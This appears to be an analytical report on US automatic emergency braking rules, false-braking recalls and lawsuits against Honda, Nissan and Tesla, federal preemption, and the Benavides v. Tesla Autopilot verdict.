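The carmakers' most serious objection was that cars would brake when they didn't need to. Toyota argued that avoiding contact at high speeds requires braking earlier, before it is clear what the driver ahead will do. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who may stop or step back on their own. A car that brakes hard for someone who would have stayed out of its path may be hit from behind.

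The Alliance used the test with the hidden child as an example. It simulated a narrow car and found that the AEB would have only 0.35 seconds to recognise the child and start braking, much less than a human driver following behind would need to react. In the worst case the test's tolerances allowed, the AEB would have 0.15 seconds. NHTSA accepted the worst-case calculation and changed the position of the parked cars in November 2024, but kept the test.

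NHTSA called the wider objection largely speculative. The simulation showed what might happen after a car braked for no reason, but not that the standard would make cars do so more often. The petitioners had given no data on that, although Volkswagen had evidently been able to collect data from millions of trips to support its case for an off switch. NHTSA had no data on it either, and assumed that false braking would be as frequent as in existing cars. It said it could deal with bad systems individually, through recalls. The Alliance thought this unfair to makers who had tuned their systems to satisfy the standard, but NHTSA replied that a maker's good intentions would not protect it from a recall.

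The assumption that the rate will not change is hard to defend as a prediction, because the standard requires cars to detect more hazards in worse light. Better sensors might keep the rate down, but nobody knows whether they will. NHTSA's fallback argument was that the rule's benefits are 17 to 21 times its costs, so it would still be worthwhile if it caused some extra rear-end crashes. At the lower ratio, those crashes would have to cancel about 94 per cent of the benefits before the costs outweighed what remained.

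That is a good argument for having the rule, but a weaker one for refusing Toyota and Volkswagen's request to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. The relevant figure for that decision is the extra benefit of requiring no contact. NHTSA estimated that, for pedestrians, this would prevent one death, three serious injuries, 31 moderate ones and 2,192 minor ones each year, worth $179.1 million or 4.9 per cent of the rule's benefits to pedestrians. For collisions between vehicles, the data were too poor for a precise figure. If the stricter test caused even a few additional deaths a year through unwanted braking, it could do more harm than good for pedestrians and drivers combined. NHTSA's position that hitting a person is unacceptable at any speed does not resolve this, because unwanted braking can also hurt people in the car behind.

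The two sides also disagreed widely about the cost of compliance. The Alliance surveyed its members and estimated $200 to $4,200 per vehicle. NHTSA objected that the higher figure included laser sensors and head-up displays, which the standard does not require. It expected most cars to need only new software and 5 per cent to need an extra radar. It calculated that the benefits would comfortably exceed the costs even if half of the cars needed the radar.

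### The court case and the proposed delay

The amendments of November 2024 clarified the warning sounds and symbols and corrected the hidden-child test, but did not change the main requirements. John Bozzella, president of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called this "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). On 17 January 2025 the Alliance asked the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the rule in case 25-1026 (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2025).

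Three days later the new Trump administration told agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) put off the effective date of the November amendments but kept the 2029 deadline for carmakers. In February the government asked the court to put the case on hold while it reviewed the rule, and the Alliance did not object. The case was still on hold in April 2026, according to Harris and colleagues, so no court has decided whether the no-contact requirement is practicable.

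On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to give the main carmakers until 1 September 2031 to comply, and small manufacturers a year longer. The 2029 deadline applies unless NHTSA adopts a final rule that changes it, although the title of its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the delay sound final. The proposal would also clarify how far the test speeds may vary and add a procedure for checking the malfunction warning, which carmakers had asked for in 2024.

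NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency cited preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. The press release gives no figures, so it is unclear how far the cars fell short of the standard. Still, the results weaken NHTSA's 2024 argument that the technology would improve fast enough for the industry to comply fully by 2029.

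Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, called the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). It noted that the 2024 rule had given the industry more than five years to comply, until September 2029, and that 90 per cent of new cars have some form of AEB. It found the delay especially puzzling because the same government department was speeding up approval of autonomous vehicles, which depend on automatic braking. Perez (2026) reports both positions in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. The 90 per cent figure is weak evidence that makers could meet the standard, because it includes systems built for the low-speed pledge. The comparison with autonomous vehicles is stronger, although these often carry more expensive sensors than ordinary cars.

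A two-year delay would put two years' worth of new cars with weaker AEB on the road. NHTSA's estimate of 362 lives saved a year is for a fleet in which every car complies, and replacing the cars on the road takes a long time. If none of the cars sold during the delay met the standard early, the estimate implies roughly 720 additional deaths, spread over the whole period those cars remained in use. The real number would probably be lower, because some makers will comply early and today's systems are better than those NHTSA used as its baseline.

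NHTSA has also asked for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking, with comments due within 60 days of the proposal's official publication. If carmakers report how often each model brakes unnecessarily per million kilometres, NHTSA could test its assumption that the rate will not rise, and check whether the models that do best in the no-contact tests brake unnecessarily more often than others.

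## Unwanted braking and loss of power: recalls, lawsuits and federal preemption

When carmakers warned that the AEB standard would cause more needless braking, NHTSA replied that it could deal with bad systems through recalls. Since 2022 it has investigated unwanted braking in about four million Hondas and Teslas, but none of the investigations has so far led to a recall. Owners have also sued, mostly over the value of their cars rather than injuries.

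### When software becomes a safety defect

Under the Safety Act, the federal statute that authorizes the FMVSS, a defect can be in a car's performance as well as in its parts, and a car is unsafe if it exposes the public to an "unreasonable risk" of accidents. Software can therefore be a safety defect even if it violates no standard and runs exactly as its programmers intended.

Courts worked out what counts as a safety defect in the 1970s, in cases about metal parts. In 1975 the federal appeals court in Washington, ruling on General Motors truck wheels that broke, held that a defect exists if a significant number of vehicles fail in ordinary use, meaning only more than a trivial number. Two years later, in a case about steering parts that snapped, General Motors argued that few people had been hurt. The same court still found the risk unreasonable because a driver who cannot steer has little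 control over the car.

The government has found it harder to prove a defect when every car occasionally does the same thing. In the 1980s it tried to make General Motors recall its X-cars, whose rear wheels allegedly locked too early under braking. It lost, and in 1988 the appeals court agreed that drivers' reports of skidding had not proved a defect, because any car can skid. Automatic emergency braking raises the same difficulty because every system sometimes brakes unnecessarily. NHTSA would probably have to identify a cause or show that one model does it unusually often or hard.

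NHTSA has used its authority over safety defects against a system that worked as designed. In its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, it identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. It concluded that the system's controls and warnings were insufficient in some circumstances for technology that needs constant driver supervision. Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot. If NHTSA can treat weak supervision of the driver as a defect, it can also treat a badly chosen threshold for braking or cutting power as one.

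### The Honda and Tesla investigations

NHTSA usually begins with a preliminary evaluation. It must then complete an engineering analysis before it can demand a recall, according to Carrier Management (2024). In February 2022 it opened preliminary evaluations of Honda and Tesla, and the two investigations have had very different outcomes.

| Vehicles | Number | Reports of unwanted braking | Crashes | Status |
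|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V and Accord | About 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | Engineering analysis since April 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | Engineering analysis since January 2025 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | About 25,900 | 0 | Closed in June 2026 without action |

The larger Honda investigation concerns the Collision Mitigation Braking System, Honda's version of automatic emergency braking (AEB). Drivers reported 93 incidents involving injury. Honda suggested to NHTSA that some customers might not have understood the system's limitations. Many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. Calling it normal does not help Honda much, because braking that is normal for the system can still be unreasonably dangerous. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* describes the same problem in the smaller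 group of Hondas, where three crashes injured eight people. NHTSA has announced no recall in either investigation, and both appear to still be open.

The Tesla investigation initially covered an estimated 416,000 cars, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), and later grew. It concerned cars that slowed unexpectedly while adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or the more advanced Full Self-Driving was on, not automatic emergency braking. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often on a sunny road with shadows across it. Those figures imply decelerations from 1.5 metres per second squared, which is gentle, to almost 9, which is close to full emergency braking.

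NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) explains why the agency closed the case. Nobody had reported a collision, the cars stayed in their lanes, and drivers usually cancelled the braking by pressing the accelerator. Some of the data fitted Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla sent out software updates in February and March 2022, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may well have worked, but NHTSA also noted that complaints rose around the time of news coverage. Some of the fall could therefore reflect fading publicity or owners getting used to the problem.

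Roughly one Tesla in 27 generated a report, compared with about one Honda in a thousand. The counts are not strictly comparable, because they depend on what each company records, but such a large gap suggests that the frequency of reports did not determine NHTSA's decisions. NHTSA closed the case in which drivers could easily correct the car and nobody had crashed. That is a defensible use of limited staff, although it relies heavily on drivers reacting quickly. NHTSA added that closing the case did not mean that no defect exists.

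### A product update or a recall

In July 2026, Honda offered new braking software for 2017–2019 CR-Vs and 2018–2020 Accords, a large part of the group under investigation. American Honda's *Product Update* (2026), a dealer bulletin dated 24 July, attributed unexpected deceleration to "software programming issues". A week later, American Honda replaced the bulletin with a version that left out the programming issues and described the same update as a way to "enhance driver experience" by changing when and how strongly the car slows down.

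A carmaker that decides its cars have a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, notify owners, repair the cars free of charge and report how many it has fixed. Dealers may not deliver an affected new car until they have repaired it. Honda also planned to notify owners of its product update, but a voluntary campaign does not carry all of these duties or create the same public record. In October 2021 NHTSA reminded Tesla that a company must file a recall even if it fixes a safety defect with an over-the-air software update.

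Tesla filed such a recall that same month. In a new test version of Full Self-Driving, a communication fault between the two chips that run the car's neural networks could make the software misjudge the speed of other vehicles, sound false collision warnings and trigger AEB. Tesla recalled 11,704 cars and sent them corrected software over the air. All but 17 had it within about a week of the faulty release, whereas a recall that required dealer visits would have taken months.

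A software remedy can also fail. In June 2022 Ford recalled 48,924 Mustang Mach-E electric cars because a high-voltage switch in the battery could overheat, for example after repeated hard acceleration. If the switch opened while the car was moving, the car lost all drive power. Ford's first remedy was software that monitored the switch and reduced the battery's output before the switch was damaged, so that the car would lose some power rather than all of it. Some repaired cars lost power anyway, and in October 2023 Ford began a second recall of about 35,000 cars to replace the hardware.

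A newer Honda investigation also concerns loss of power. NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of 1,033,632 vehicles on 16 November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe into 1 Million Hondas Over Auto Stop-Start Failures* (2026). The affected cars switch off the engine at a complete stop to save fuel, and sometimes do not restart it when the driver releases the brake. Potter's *Over 1 Million Honda And Acura Vehicles Face Start/Stop Failure* reports that NHTSA had 701 complaints from owners when it began the investigation. The danger comes from other traffic, because the stationary car may be waiting to turn across it or may be at the front of a queue on a fast road.

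### Class actions against Honda and Nissan

Owners who never crashed can still claim that they paid too much for a car with a defective braking system. Each claim is small, so lawyers try to combine thousands of them in a *class action*. The court must first certify the class, which requires at least one important question that has the same answer for every member. In most class actions seeking money, the common questions must also outweigh the individual ones.

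The plaintiffs in *Kathleen A. Cadena, et al. v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc* (US District Court for the Central District of California, 2024) alleged that 2017–2019 Honda CR-Vs and 2018–2020 Accords braked hard with nothing in the way. Their technical expert, Roland Hoover, relied partly on Honda's specification, under which any false positives were "unacceptable". Honda objected that he had neither inspected the cars nor examined the software. Judge Michael Fitzgerald let Hoover testify about the defect but excluded his opinions on safety, which he had not disclosed in his report.

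Fitzgerald certified claims for consumer protection, implied warranty and negligent design. He reasoned that a software defect would affect every car with the system. Gibbs Mura's *Honda Accord and CR-V Automatic Braking Lawsuit*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, lists classes in eight states. The plaintiffs' experts designed a survey in which people would choose between cars with different features. A statistician could then use the answers to estimate how much less a buyer would pay for a car that brakes for no reason.

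The case reached a jury in March 2026. Honda's lawyer argued that the system was not perfect but not defective by industry standards (Varona, 2026, *Honda System Not 'Perfect,' But Also Not Defective, Jury Told*). Honda also pointed to the warnings in its manuals. After a two-week trial, the jurors rejected the contract claims of the California and New York classes. They could not agree on a claim under California's consumer protection law, which remained unresolved (Daily Journal, 2026, *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action*).

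Honda's specification probably helped the plaintiffs less than they had hoped. Engineers often set targets that no product fully meets, and a carmaker that wrote "some false positives are acceptable" would be worse off in court. The specification shows that Honda knew false braking was a problem to avoid, but the jury had to decide whether the car Honda sold was good enough.

The new software came four months after that verdict. In a future federal trial, the rules of evidence would generally stop a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove that the earlier design was defective. The plaintiff could still use it to show that a better design was feasible, if Honda disputed that. Another group of Honda owners has a similar case in the same court. According to Bloomberg Law's *Honda Trims Claims in Automatic Brake System Defect Class Action* (2025), a judge dismissed some of their warranty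 claims in February 2025 because they had not alleged giving Honda a chance to repair the cars, but let consumer protection claims continue.

Nissan's case depended on its software updates. Its automatic braking system used a radar, a control unit and the brakes. It already guarded against mistakes by limiting heavy braking above 25 mph and releasing the brakes if the driver steered or accelerated. But in 2017 drivers began to report what engineers called phantom activations at low overpasses, at railway crossings and in parking garages. When a car drove up a ramp, the radar could register a low structure overhead as a wall. On a bend, it could register a car in the next lane as directly ahead.

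Nissan could not change the radar hardware in cars it had sold, so it released software updates in 2018 (S1) and 2019 (S2). By August 2022, about 63 per cent of owners had S2. Owners from ten states sued over 14 combinations of model and year, all with the same radar. They argued that the radar was the common defect, and a trial judge certified ten classes.

The Sixth Circuit federal appeals court, which covers Tennessee, reversed that decision in *In re Nissan North America* (Sutton, 2024). Nissan had evidence that warranty claims fell after the updates, so a jury might find a defect in cars with the original software but not in cars with S2. In that case, whether the braking system is defective would have no single answer for the class. What Nissan knew also changed over time, because it could reasonably believe that each update had fixed or reduced the problem.

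The plaintiffs' expert thought the updates made little difference, but he had not tested any car with S2. Sutton held that the trial judge must check whether such expert testimony is reliable before using it to certify a class. He also told the judge to analyze each legal claim separately. For example, Pennsylvania's warranty law might require owners to have experienced false braking, and many had not. The court sent the case back without deciding whether any Nissan was defective.

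Fitzgerald treated software as something the Hondas had in common, while Sutton treated its successive versions as a difference among the Nissans. Both approaches can be right on their facts, since owners whose cars all run the same code do share a question. Sutton contrasted the Nissans with an earlier case in which his court had allowed a class of drivers whose accelerators stuck because of an identical throttle part. Such claims are still easier to combine when the alleged defect is in the hardware. Miller Shah LLP, a plaintiffs' firm, reports that a California federal judge certified classes of Acura MDX owners in November 2025 over engine wiring that allegedly causes sudden deceleration and stalls.

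Sutton's rule gives carmakers a good reason to issue repairs, but it could also reward a carmaker that issues frequent updates of little value. Plaintiffs' lawyers can respond by defining a class around a single software version, such as owners who still have the original. They would then need expert tests of that version and records of which cars had it and when.

### Who pays when false braking causes a collision

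There is very little American case law on injuries from false braking, so courts would have to apply general principles. *Products-liability defects in collision-mitigation systems* (Slavik, 2025), a guide for plaintiffs' lawyers, deals mainly with cars that fail to brake and cites no decided case in which needless braking injured someone. Insurers probably settle many such claims as ordinary rear-end collisions, and the driver behind may not realise that the car in front braked by itself.

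The following driver is usually blamed first. Many states presume that a driver who hits the car in front was negligent, although the driver can rebut this, for example by proving that the car ahead stopped suddenly where nobody would expect it. The gap needed to avoid a collision depends heavily on how long the false braking lasts. Suppose that both cars are travelling at 110 km/h and the one in front brakes at 9 metres per second squared. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then slows at 7 metres per second squared. A gap of about 15 metres is enough if the false braking lasts one second, but if the car in front brakes to a halt, the driver behind needs about 61 metres, or two seconds at that speed.

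In the first case, only someone driving about half a second behind would hit the car, and a jury would probably put most of the blame on that driver. In the second, a driver one and a half seconds behind would also crash. That driver was following somewhat closely, but the maker let the car stop completely on a motorway without confirming there was an obstacle.

The driver of the braking car is usually not at fault unless they kept using the system at an overpass where it had repeatedly braked, or ignored a recall notice for months. A passenger in that car is usually blameless and can sue everyone else involved. If the jury assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the following driver and 40 per cent to the maker, some states let the passenger collect the full damages from either. Other states make each pay only its own share, so the passenger may not recover the full amount if the following driver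 has little insurance.

Slavik expects makers to argue that AEB only assists the driver, that the manual disclosed its limits, and that the design was the best available. The first argument is weaker when the system braked against the driver's wishes. The second is weak against someone injured in the car behind, who had no reason to read the manual. The third could succeed if every comparable system at the time made the same mistake. To answer the third argument, Slavik advises lawyers to preserve the car and its sensor calibration early and to demand the maker's software history. This is especially important after false braking, because an update may replace the code that was running during the crash.

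### Whether a federal standard blocks the claim

A maker may also argue that federal law displaces the claim. Under the Safety Act, a state may not set its own standard for an aspect of performance that an FMVSS covers unless the two standards are identical. But the act has a *saving clause*, under which compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". The Supreme Court has twice decided how far this clause protects common-law claims.

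*Geier v. American Honda* (2000) concerned a woman who drove her 1987 Accord into a tree and argued that it should have had an airbag. The federal standard then required airbags or other automatic protection in only some new cars. The government wanted a mix of devices introduced gradually, so that costs could fall and the public could get used to them. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the saving clause meant such claims were not expressly forbidden, but did not protect a claim that actually conflicted with federal law. A state duty to put airbags in every car would have defeated the government's plan, so Geier lost.

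In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), a passenger died while wearing a lap belt in the middle row of a minivan. Her family argued that the seat should have had a shoulder belt too, but the federal standard let makers install either a lap belt alone or one with a shoulder belt. The Court unanimously allowed the claim, because the government had left makers the choice only because it doubted that requiring the better belt would be worth the cost. A federal option therefore blocks a state claim only if keeping the option open was an important purpose of the rule.

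The Arizona Supreme Court applied these cases to automatic emergency braking (AEB) in *Varela v. FCA* (2022). A Jeep without AEB had hit a car stopped in traffic, killing a four-year-old girl. Her mother argued that FCA, the maker, should have fitted AEB as standard. FCA replied that NHTSA had deliberately chosen to encourage the technology through voluntary commitments instead of a rule. The court found no conflict, because a decision not to regulate yet is not a federal law barring states from holding makers liable. The ruling let the claim go ahead but did not decide whether the Jeep was defective.

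FMVSS 127 will set a binding standard where there is now none. The result in *Varela* would probably stay the same, because the Safety Act treats its standards as minimums that makers can exceed. Claims about unwanted braking are more complicated, since the plaintiff often wants the car to do less. In those cases, the outcome would depend on whether the proposed alternative could legally be sold.

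| What the plaintiff says the car should have had | Would it comply with FMVSS 127? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A switch to turn AEB off | No, except in police vehicles | Federal law blocks the claim |
| A higher threshold that lets the car touch a test pedestrian | No | Federal law blocks the claim |
| An override that works when the driver presses the accelerator | Apparently yes | The claim continues |
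| Better sensors that can recognise an overpass | Yes | The claim continues |

Makers could try a broader argument based on *Geier*, that NHTSA balanced missed braking against needless braking and that a jury may not strike a different balance. The rule's history gives them little support. It looks much closer to *Williamson*, because NHTSA let makers decide when the car should brake and did not set a desirable rate of false braking that a verdict could upset.

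The period before the deadline is less certain. A maker whose car lacks adequate AEB in 2028 could argue that the years of lead time resemble the gradual introduction in *Geier*. But NHTSA is allowing time for engineering, and has not said it wants some cars to go without AEB in the meantime. If it does move the deadline to 2031, its doubts about the technology may help makers argue that a better system was not yet feasible. A jury can weigh that argument as a defence to a design-defect claim, but it is not a reason to stop the case before trial.

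### Who may switch the equipment off

A driver whose car keeps braking for no reason might ask a garage to disable the system. The Safety Act forbids manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses to knowingly "make inoperative" any device installed to comply with an FMVSS, except temporarily for repairs or tests. The ban does not apply to owners who disable equipment on their own cars, but state law may forbid it, and they may face a negligence claim after a crash.

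The words "to comply with an FMVSS" exclude most of today's interventions. No standard in force yet requires AEB or brake-throttle override, so a dealer who disables either one now does not normally break this rule. Once FMVSS 127 applies, a garage that disconnects the AEB of a car built under that standard will break federal law, even if the owner requests it in writing.

The ban will also restrict how makers repair unwanted braking, because it still applies to them after the sale. A maker could respond to complaints with a software update that delays braking. If its engineers know that the updated cars would no longer avoid the test pedestrian in the dark, the maker will probably have violated the ban. It would need a repair that reduces false braking and still passes every test, which may mean replacing sensors at its own expense.

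## Benavides v. Tesla and the Katy crash: liability for not overruling the driver

While Honda and Nissan owners sued over unwanted braking, the families of people killed in two Tesla crashes complained that the cars had failed to brake. In each crash, the driver had pressed the accelerator while a driver assistance system was on, and the car responded to the pedal. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, about a 2019 crash in Florida, a jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million. The second crash killed a woman in her home in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, and her family has sued Tesla and the driver.

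### The last minute on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, hoping it would help with a 100-mile drive he made two or three times a week. The car had Autopilot, a Level 2 system that combined adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. On 25 April 2019 McGee was a few miles from his home in Key Largo, on a rural two-lane road that ends at a T-junction with a stop sign. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing near a Chevrolet Tahoe parked off the road at the junction.

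Autopilot's cruise control would not exceed 45 mph on roads of this kind, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. The table is based on the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), except for the row on McGee's hands, which comes from a motion by Tesla (2025). The distances assume a steady 62 mph.

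| Seconds before impact | Distance to go | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 1.8 km | The dashboard showed a message that cruise control would not brake |
| 20 | 550 m | From here on, the car continuously detected McGee's hands on the wheel |
| 11 | 305 m | An attentive driver would have had a clear view of the junction by now |
| 5.8 | 160 m | The Tahoe came within the collision warning's range, as the owner's manual gives it |
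| 1.65 | 46 m | Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert and no recorded cause |
| 0 | 0 m | The car hit the side of the Tahoe |

At some point McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no warning and did not brake. The car hit the Tahoe and pushed it into the couple, killing Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Angulo.

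McGee had pressed the accelerator no more than 20 per cent of the way down, which was too little to switch Autopilot off. Autosteer kept steering. Cruise control stopped enforcing its 45 mph limit, but would have resumed as soon as he lifted his foot. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled automatic emergency braking, which could work at up to 90 mph.

The car could have started braking 160 metres away and stopped with about 100 metres to spare, because stopping from 62 mph takes about 55 metres at a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. Even if it had started braking only when Autopilot switched itself off, the same deceleration would have cut the impact speed to roughly 25 mph.

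McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later accepted that it was his job to notice the stop sign, and that he knew Autopilot would not stop for one. But he also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

### Three features the car did not have

The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate, argued that Tesla should have restricted where Autopilot worked, monitored drivers with a camera, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. Only the braking would have required the car to override the accelerator while McGee was pressing it. The other two measures would have taken effect earlier, by making Autopilot unavailable or by getting McGee to look up.

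The owner's manual said that Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. *Geofencing* would have prevented this by checking the car's position against a map. Tesla replied that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 and only the Cadillac CT6, which had a hands-free system, used geofencing. It added that Autopilot relied on lane markings and had little need for a map. But the 45 mph limit applied only away from highways, so the software evidently had some way of telling the roads apart.

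It is less clear that geofencing would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs' engineering expert, Alan Moore, accepted that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and crashed without Autopilot, as other drivers had done at the same stop sign. Still, a driver who has to steer can't search the floor for long, especially on a road with curves.

The evidence about monitoring was stronger. Autopilot checked attention by measuring the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. After three ignored warnings, it locked the driver out for the rest of the drive, which the parties called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He usually pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and was using Autopilot again after an average of two and a half minutes. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have caused another.

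Moore proposed a one-week lockout. Tesla objected that nobody could know whether McGee would have been locked out on the day of the crash, since a longer penalty would have changed the timing of every later strikeout. Judge Beth Bloom thought Moore's theory still worked, because the threat of losing Autopilot for a week might have made McGee pay attention, and if it hadn't, he would have been much more likely to have lost access before the crash. Tesla has since introduced a one-week lockout.

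Tesla also relied on McGee's hands having been on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. This supports its argument that he was in control, but it also shows the sensor's weakness, because the system counted a driver who was holding the wheel and looking at the floor as attentive. A camera might have detected where he was looking, although Tesla said that only four models had one at the time.

The third theory had the weakest evidence. Moore never firmly concluded that the emergency braking should have activated. Tesla said that every such system in 2019 responded only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and that tests of the best cars of that year showed none could have avoided this crash. Tesla also said that the car had detected the Tahoe in *shadow mode*, in which software under development records what it perceives but can't control the car. If so, the sensors could pick up the Tahoe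 on this occasion, but one detection doesn't establish how often the same software would have reported an obstacle that wasn't there.

### Warnings and missing crash data

The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. Autosteer displayed a reminder to keep both hands on the wheel each time a driver engaged it, and the manual contained several pages of warnings. Tesla argued that McGee had not read the manual, so a better one would not have helped. The parties disputed whether he had read it, but the argument applies only to written warnings, not to an alert such as a loud chime at the end of the road.

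Tesla's publicity complicated its position. Before McGee bought the car, the company had released a video stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the footage was staged. In 2016 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the radar would trigger braking for anything large and dense, even "an alien spaceship", and that this would probably work better with Autopilot on. There is no evidence that McGee heard either claim. Another of the plaintiffs' experts, Mary Cummings, conceded that she had no empirical data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused people. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 per cent, thought the car could drive itself, a belief that would be dangerous if they acted on it.

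The parties also fought over the car's data. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Tesla told the plaintiffs some of the crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered it. In its motion, Tesla called this part of the trial a "sideshow" and noted that Bloom had found before trial that there was no bad faith and no harm to the plaintiffs' case. Electrek reports, however, that she sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

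The dispute matters beyond this case because a plaintiff who says a car should have intervened usually has to show what the car had detected, and the maker often controls that evidence.

### The verdict and the judge's refusal to overturn it

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, $59 million of this was for the pain and suffering of Benavides Leon's parents. The other $70 million was for Angulo. Tesla's share came to $42.57 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

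Tesla asked Bloom to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, but she refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Bloom could uphold the verdict even if she would not have reached it herself. On a motion of this kind, the judge views the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that won. She can enter judgment for the loser only if a reasonable jury would have had no legally sufficient basis for its finding. A new trial is somewhat easier to get. A judge can order one if, for example, the verdict goes against the clear weight of the evidence, but Bloom refused that too.

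### Would a driver expect the car to take over?

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, in case 26-10858. Several business groups, the largest of which is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. The Chamber's case page lists the appeal as pending (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

Florida uses both of the usual tests for a design defect. On one of them, the consumer-expectations test, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that drivers who are steering and accelerating would not expect the car to "retake control". Tesla made the same point in the trial court, saying that no car in existence would have stopped while its driver was telling it to "go".

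This seems right for a driver who floors the accelerator, but McGee was pressing lightly and Autosteer was still steering. The message on his dashboard said only that cruise control would not brake. An ordinary buyer might reasonably think that emergency braking was still available as a last resort, which is roughly how Musk had described it. But McGee had driven this road dozens of times and had braked for the stop sign himself each time, so he had no reason to expect the car to do it for him that night.

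Under the risk-utility test, the parties dispute which alternative designs were reasonable in 2019. Under a Florida statute, the jury "shall consider" the state of the art at the time of manufacture, and Tesla argues that this protects a car that was as good as any other in 2019. The Chamber warns that jurors might otherwise judge an old car by features that have since become common.

That is a real risk in a fast-moving field, but the statute tells the jury to consider the state of the art and does not give the maker immunity. The feature in question also matters. Geofencing and driver cameras were rare in 2019, but they existed, so Tesla could probably have installed them. However, nobody has identified a car from that year that would have braked for the Tahoe.

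Tesla's other argument is that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will also brake for things that pose no danger, and it says the plaintiffs' experts offered no evidence against this. The argument is plausible, since many Tesla owners have complained of phantom braking. But the trade-off is most serious for hard braking, because a false warning chime is unlikely to cause a rear-end collision. False chimes can still do harm, because drivers who hear too many of them learn to ignore real warnings.

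"Outside the lane" is also an odd description of the hazard at Key Largo. At a T-junction the lane ends, and an object straight ahead is in the path of any car that fails to turn. The car had detected the end of the drivable road. A warning given when the road was about to end and the car wasn't slowing would cause far fewer false alarms than one given for every vehicle parked on a verge, although drivers who brake late would sometimes trigger it.

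Tesla argues that it is entitled to a new trial if even one of the theories that went to the jury lacked enough evidence. If the appeals court agrees, the weakness of the braking theory could undo the whole verdict, even though the evidence about McGee's 23 strikeouts is stronger.

### Punitive damages in Florida

A plaintiff seeking punitive damages from a manufacturer in Florida needs clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and the state's supreme court has compared the required recklessness to manslaughter. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, argues that Tesla's conduct falls well short of this standard because the company followed industry standards, took steps to reduce misuse, and was less to blame than the driver.

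Tesla's best authority is *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. The court found that Autopilot was state of the art and that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misusing it. Federal courts normally follow such decisions on state law unless they have good reason to think the state's supreme court would disagree. The plaintiffs could respond that the court decided *Banner* before trial, whereas the Miami jury heard weeks of evidence, including how often the car had recorded McGee's inattention and only locked him out of Autopilot for a few minutes.

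Even if punitive damages are available, the amount may be too high. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages, and the parties disagree about which figure to multiply. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Bloom used the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. The Chamber would use only Tesla's share, $42.57 million. It cites a 2023 Florida Supreme Court case in which the jury had found a tobacco company 50 per cent responsible for a $300,000 loss, and the court compared the punitive award with the company's $150,000 share. Electrek reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the smaller figure.

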